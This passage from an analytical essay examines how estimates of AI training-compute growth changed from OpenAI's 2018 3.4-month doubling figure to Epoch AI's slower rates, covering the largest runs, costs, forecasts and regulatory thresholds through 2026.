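An appendix to the paper suggests otherwise. In it, Sevilla and colleagues fitted trends to the systems in their own dataset from the years OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. (The text dates AlphaZero to December 2018, but the table has the right year.) They then did the same for the following years and for the whole period. These are the doubling times in months, with 95% intervals in brackets:

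| Period | All systems | Regular-scale | Large-scale (from late 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to AlphaZero | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5) |
| AlphaZero to February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) |
| AlexNet to February 2022 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2) |

For the period OpenAI studied, the newer dataset has 31 systems, about twice as many as OpenAI had, chosen by different criteria. It gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval that easily includes OpenAI's 3.4. This broadly confirms OpenAI's result for those years, though not very precisely, since the interval runs from fourfold to nearly twentyfold growth a year.

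For the whole period to 2022, the interval for the doubling time excludes 3.4 months. The estimate therefore changed mostly because the later studies covered a longer period and grouped systems differently, not because the original estimates were mistaken.

Sevilla and colleagues thought either the longer period or the separate treatment of large-scale systems was enough to explain the difference. The longer period appears to matter more, based on their figures. Extending the data to 2022 raises the doubling time from 3.7 to 5.7 months with the large-scale systems still included, while removing those systems within OpenAI's period raises it only to 4.5 months.

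Epoch AI's factor of two is thus a fair criticism of forecasts that extended the 3.4-month trend past 2017, but not of OpenAI's measurement.

### One trend or two

One of two explanations Sevilla and colleagues offered for the change is that a single trend may have slowed after 2017, from doubling about every four months to about every five. In that case, OpenAI happened to measure the faster part.

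Alternatively, the large-scale systems formed a new trend in late 2015, and OpenAI fitted one line through them and the other systems. These systems all came near the end of the period OpenAI studied, so they made the line steeper. Without them, growth was about the same before and after AlphaZero, with doubling times of 4.5 and 4.2 months.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred the explanation with two trends. It seemed to predict events after 2017 better, since Lyzhov had found that OpenAI's single trend didn't extend beyond that year. They also thought a sharp change in funding explained the large-scale systems. Outsiders estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million, AlphaStar $12 million and GPT-3 $4.6 million. The first two brought DeepMind a lot of publicity, and OpenAI could sell access to the third. But Sevilla and colleagues cautioned that these estimates were rough, and that outsiders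 couldn't easily tell whether such projects were different in kind.

I don't think either reason settles the matter.

 

A single trend that slowed after 2017 would fit Lyzhov's finding just as well. The cost estimates also fall from one system to the next, which looks more like a few exceptional projects than a new trend in spending. For the whole sample, the intervals before and after AlphaZero overlap so much that the data are only weak evidence of a slowdown.

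OpenAI's claim was about the largest training runs, and their growth slowed even under the explanation with two trends. Training compute for large-scale systems doubled every 3.0 months up to AlphaZero and every 8.7 months afterwards, and the uncertainty ranges for the two figures don't overlap. The 3.0-month figure needs some caution because it comes from only seven systems. The table also has the fitted line rising from 2 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^23 operations in 27 months, which would mean doubling every 1.3 months, so one of those numbers must be wrong.

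Sevilla and colleagues suggested several possible causes for slower growth among the largest models: the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting a model across many chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept secret. The shortage began too late to explain why the record for training compute did not rise in 2018 and 2019.

### Why the overall figure is slower than both halves

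For all systems together, compute doubled every 3.7 months before AlphaZero and every 4.5 months after it. Over the whole period it doubled every 5.7 months, although one would expect a figure between the other two.

A single line fitted to all the points is flatter than either of the two separate lines because the later line starts well below where the earlier one ends. The line for 2012 to 2017 ends at about 10^21 operations, or 12 petaflop/s-days. The line for the later years begins at about 5 × 10^19, a twentieth as much.

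The twentyfold drop between the two trend lines in December 2017 comes from a change in the mix of systems in the sample, not a sudden fall in the size of training runs. The earlier period ends with several enormous game-playing systems, which pull up the end of its line. The later period has 62 systems in just over four years, many of which used modest amounts of compute, compared with 31 systems in the previous five years.

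Removing the large-scale systems only reduces the drop to about fivefold, so the doubling time for the regular-scale systems is still longer overall (5.7 months) than before the split at AlphaZero (4.5 months) or after it (4.2 months). Moving the split to the start of 2016 makes the lines meet at about 3 × 10^18 operations and lengthens the doubling times to 5.3 months before the split and 5.9 after.

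The mix of fields also affects the measured growth rate. From 2009 to 2022, compute doubled every 4.8 months for language systems and every 6.0 months for vision systems. The 13 game-playing systems included the largest systems of 2017, but they show no clear trend because the interval for their annual growth runs from none to more than tenfold.

### AlphaGo and the choice of systems

Two of those systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, have an especially strong influence. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found that these two used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. The next model on a similar scale, Google's chatbot Meena, didn't appear until 2020.

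Points that far above the others make a fitted line steeper if they come near the end of the period and flatter if near the beginning. The two AlphaGo systems come at the end of OpenAI's data but near the beginning of the large-scale trend, so they exaggerate the contrast between fast growth before 2018 and slow growth afterwards. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024) leaves them out when estimating the slowdown among the largest models, partly because most of their compute went into simulating games.

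But OpenAI's figure doesn't seem to depend on AlphaGo Zero alone. By OpenAI's estimates, Google's translation system of September 2016 took about 14,600 times as much compute to train as AlexNet had four years earlier, which is one doubling every 3.5 months. The estimate for the translation system is uncertain, but even if it is wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the doubling time stays between 3.1 and 3.9 months.

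Sevilla and colleagues also examined record-setters, meaning systems that used more compute than every earlier one. They cautioned against fitting trends to these, because a few outliers can dominate the result, but acknowledged that the largest models are arguably the most likely to advance the frontier. For 2016 to 2022, the doubling time varies a good deal with the choice of systems:

| Systems included | Number | Doubling time (months) |
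|---|---|---|
| Regular-scale | 60 | 5.9 |
| All milestone systems | 79 | 6.7 |
| Record-setters without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 9 | 7.5 |
| Record-setters | 7 | 8.5 |
| Large-scale | 19 | 10.7 |

Leaving out the two AlphaGo systems increases the number of record-setting models, because later models no longer have to exceed those systems' training compute. It also makes the growth look much steadier. But none of these choices gives a doubling time close to 3.4 months.

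The trend for the largest systems is more useful for predicting when the biggest training run will become unaffordable, while the trend for all milestone systems better reflects the compute behind a typical influential result. OpenAI's fifteen systems were somewhere between these two groups. Its selection criteria are too vague to apply exactly to the larger dataset, so it is hard to tell how much of the slower growth comes from the choice of systems and how much from the extra years.

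## Training compute from 2022 to 2026 and its use in forecasts

In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the 2022 analysis with three times as many compute estimates. It found that training compute for notable models, a category much like the earlier "milestone" systems, had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.9 months. The 2022 result had therefore held up. There were so few models from after February 2022 that the 90% interval for growth in that period ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year, which was too wide to confirm the result on its own.

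### The slowdown among the largest models

Epoch AI replaced the old large-scale category with the simpler category of *frontier models*, those that rank among the ten largest by training compute at their release. Compute for these models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but a line with a bend fits the data much better than a straight one. In Epoch AI's preferred fit, which excludes the two AlphaGo outliers, growth slows to 4.2-fold a year after about 2018. Including the outliers lowers the later rate to 3.3-fold, while letting the line jump as well as bend raises it to 4.8-fold. These rates are all far below the 11.5-fold annual growth in OpenAI's trend.

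Epoch AI's tentative explanation is a "compute overhang". Before 2018, experiments used far less computing power than was available, so when researchers found that bigger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly. Beyond about 10^22 operations, or 116 petaflop/s-days, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips.

OpenAI's data make this explanation plausible. Between AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search, the number of chips used rose 400-fold, from 2 to 800. Another such rise would require 320,000 chips, and even in February 2025 the largest AI data centre had the computing power of only about 200,000 H100s (Nvidia's main AI chip from 2023), by Epoch AI's count. But Epoch AI wasn't confident in the explanation, and a change in the growth rate can't confirm it.

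Compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the 3.4 months reported in 2018. But for the first part of that period, language models were catching up with the largest systems of other kinds, which they did around the release of GPT-3 in 2020. After that, compute for the ten largest language models grew about 5-fold a year.

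Epoch AI also checked whether growth of 4-fold or 5-fold a year from GPT-3 would have predicted the size of two later models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The table adds the same calculation for a 3.4-month doubling time:

| Growth from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 (operations) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5-fold a year | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
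| Doubling every 3.4 months | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual run | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

The match is good partly because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were among the models used to calculate the growth rates. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI got 3.2-fold growth for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extrapolating those rates gives between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4. The estimate for the actual run falls inside that range, but the range is wide.

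### The largest known run

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. The November update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the same rate, equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months. The largest known training run was still the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

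The known record had barely risen since Grok 3, released in February 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. If the largest training run grew 5-fold a year from Grok 4, it would reach around 5 × 10^27 operations by December 2026, ten times the known record.

Either the largest training runs stopped growing or companies stopped disclosing enough to show whether they had. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The 5-fold rate is therefore much better established before that point than after it.

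Data centres are easier to observe than training runs. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Training runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year, so the two together would allow training compute to grow 4.6-fold a year. Companies could therefore have stayed close to the trend, though this doesn't show that any of them used a whole site to train one model. One forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, offers a guess that models had used only 10 to 25 times the training compute of the original GPT-4, which would be no more than about Grok 4's.

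When a developer publishes too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI infers it from test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's scores. On models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method doesn't work for "reasoning" models, which also use a lot of compute when they answer. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list therefore has no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

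These estimates can be imprecise. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, the test-score method gives 6.4 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI later assumed that the model's main training phase cost around $200 million. At Grok 4's cost per operation, that would buy about 2 × 10^26 operations, three times the test-score estimate. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* allows for errors of up to a factor of 3 in its most confident estimates and 30 in its most speculative ones.

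Grok 4's figure is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based largely on xAI's often vague public statements. The chips would have had to average about 57% of their peak 16-bit speed to perform 5 × 10^26 operations in that time. At a third of peak speed, which OpenAI assumed in 2018, they would have performed 2.9 × 10^26.

### The 2018 line extended to Grok 4

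The trend line that Lohn and Musser used stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out in May 2020. Grok 4 appeared 62 months later, which is just over 18 doublings at 3.4 months each:

20,000 × 2^(62/3.4) ≈ 6 billion petaflop/s-days

Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, or about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, which is roughly a thousandth of the value on the extrapolated 3.4-month trend line. The line was already 5.5 times too high for GPT-3, and slower growth since then accounts for the remaining factor of about 190. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were ten times too low, the line would still be about a hundred times too high.

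How fast compute actually grew depends on the starting point:

| Growth to Grok 4 from | Compute at the start (petaflop/s-days) | Months | Doublings | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | 0.0054 | 154 | 30.0 | 5.1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 1,860 | 93 | 11.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3,640 | 62 | 10.6 | 5.8 |

Measuring from AlphaGo Zero rather than GPT-3 includes the period between 2017 and 2020, when training compute barely grew. If the calculation from GPT-3 ends instead at Grok 3, which came five months before the original end point and was almost as large, the doubling time falls to 5.4 months.

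### Costs compared with the old limits

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million at market rental prices. Lohn and Musser calculated a similar cost, $450 million, for a model on the trend line at the end of 2021, so spending reached that level three and a half years later than the trend projected.

Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month trend would become unaffordable, even though compute became much cheaper. Grok 4 works out at about $85 per petaflop/s-day, compared with the $450 that Lohn and Musser had used. At $85, the 6 billion petaflop/s-days on the trend line would still cost about $500 billion. That is more than the $200 billion that Carey thought the US government could spend on one experiment, and more than the Apollo programme's yearly cost as Lohn and Musser scaled it to today's economy.

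Because growth has slowed, actual runs remain well below these limits. Grok 4 cost about a fortieth of Carey's $20 billion ceiling for a company. Epoch AI finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a single run would cost $20 billion in mid-2028 and $200 billion in 2030.

However, the company ceiling now looks too low. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This covers much more than one training run, but it shows that companies can raise far more for computing than Carey allowed for.

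### What drives the growth now

Epoch AI estimates that since 2018, the number of chips in frontier training runs has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of the runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 41% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, less than the measured 4.2-fold, because Epoch AI doesn't have all three numbers for every model. Between AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search, more chips accounted for about 70% of the growth.

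Run length may soon stop contributing. Suppose a company wants a model ready by a certain date. Starting earlier gives it more time to train, but commits it to older chips and older algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *L* is worth something proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is highest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3-fold a year and the improvement in computing per dollar at 1.35-fold. Then:

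*g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year, so *L* ≈ 1/1.40 years ≈ 8.6 months

This matches Epoch AI's own estimate of the longest training run worth doing. Run length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate frontier language models would reach the limit around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). If runs then stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold, a doubling time of 6.5 months, unless companies added chips faster.

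The supply of chips could slow growth further. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled, they would be using about 80% of it within five years. Their compute could then grow little faster than the total. For it to keep quadrupling each year, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

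In 2018 OpenAI pointed to the world's trillion-dollar hardware budget as a sign that absolute limits were far away. Spending on AI alone is now approaching that level.

### Forecasts that use the slower rates

In 2022 Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation of how long the trend could last, using its own six-month doubling time. Slower growth can continue for longer before it becomes unaffordable. Epoch AI estimated about 8, 12 or 18 years, depending on how quickly compute became cheaper, and gave most of the weight to 8. After that, growth would return to roughly the rate of Moore's law.

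Epoch AI then simulated 10,000 paths for training compute and compared them with the requirements in Cotra's biological anchors report. The median path passes the lowest of her six anchors in 2030, the median requirement in 2046 and the highest in 2072. These dates don't account for improvements in algorithms, and Epoch AI called them projections of past trends rather than predictions.

For 2025, it projected that the largest run would use about 8 × 10^25 operations, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10^26. At the start of that year, the largest known run had used 5 × 10^25, close to the projection. In February, Grok 3 used more than three times the upper bound. Cotra's own figure for 2025, made two years earlier, was closer to the compute used for Grok 4. She had assumed $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26 operations, and xAI got slightly more compute for about half the money.

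Growth rates also matter to regulators who use compute to decide which models to oversee. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks". At 5-fold growth a year, frontier training compute increases tenfold in 17 months. GPT-4 was the first known model above 10^25, in March 2023. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 and could not rule out another 22.

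Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extends such counts to 2030. It projects the compute of the largest training run from investment, computing power per dollar and run length, then assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below that level much as it has been in the past. In the median scenario, compute for the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and 235 notable models exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. The number is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. In all three cases, a fixed threshold would soon cover many models.

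Some newer models of AI timelines treat compute growth as one of several inputs. *GATE* (2025) connects AI development to the automation of work and to economic growth. Its users can change the limits on hardware efficiency, the returns to research and the requirements for full automation.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, also projects how companies will divide their compute. The leading company eventually devotes 35% of its compute to research experiments, 20% to generating synthetic training data, and about 20% to training runs. Even so, training runs use more than 20 times as much compute as in 2024.

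### What the final run leaves out

OpenAI's 2018 figures and most later ones count only the final training run, which is a small part of what developers now spend. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, final runs made up about 23% and 12%, respectively. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

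In pre-training, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then shapes its behavior, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. From September 2024, new reinforcement-learning methods made extra post-training so effective that, by a rough estimate, a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training.

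Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this is why OpenAI could make a better model with a smaller final run. A graph of training compute would show GPT-5 as a step backwards. Grok 4 is another example. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, yet Epoch AI's totals for the two models are almost the same.

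The savings from this shift can't last long. If post-training compute starts at a hundredth of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, one estimate of its recent pace, it matches pre-training in eight months. After that, scaling up post-training further makes total compute much larger. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

Better algorithms also account for more of the progress than they did in OpenAI's data. From 2012 to 2018, they cut the compute needed to match AlexNet 25-fold while the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, so algorithms contributed about a fifth of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI more recently estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year. With compute growing 5-fold a year, algorithms now contribute about two fifths. The comparison is rough because the 25-fold figure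 is for image classifiers, while the 3-fold figure is for language models and has an interval of 2-fold to 6-fold.

Inference has also become more important, because reasoning models give better answers when they use more compute on each question. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and that in 2025 OpenAI split it about equally between inference and research and development (R&D). If final training runs still took a tenth of the R&D compute, they used only about a twentieth of the total.

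The boundaries of a training run are also getting harder to define, because a company can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Counting only the smaller model's own training leaves out compute that helped produce it, but adding the large model's training would count the same operations again for every model that learned from it.
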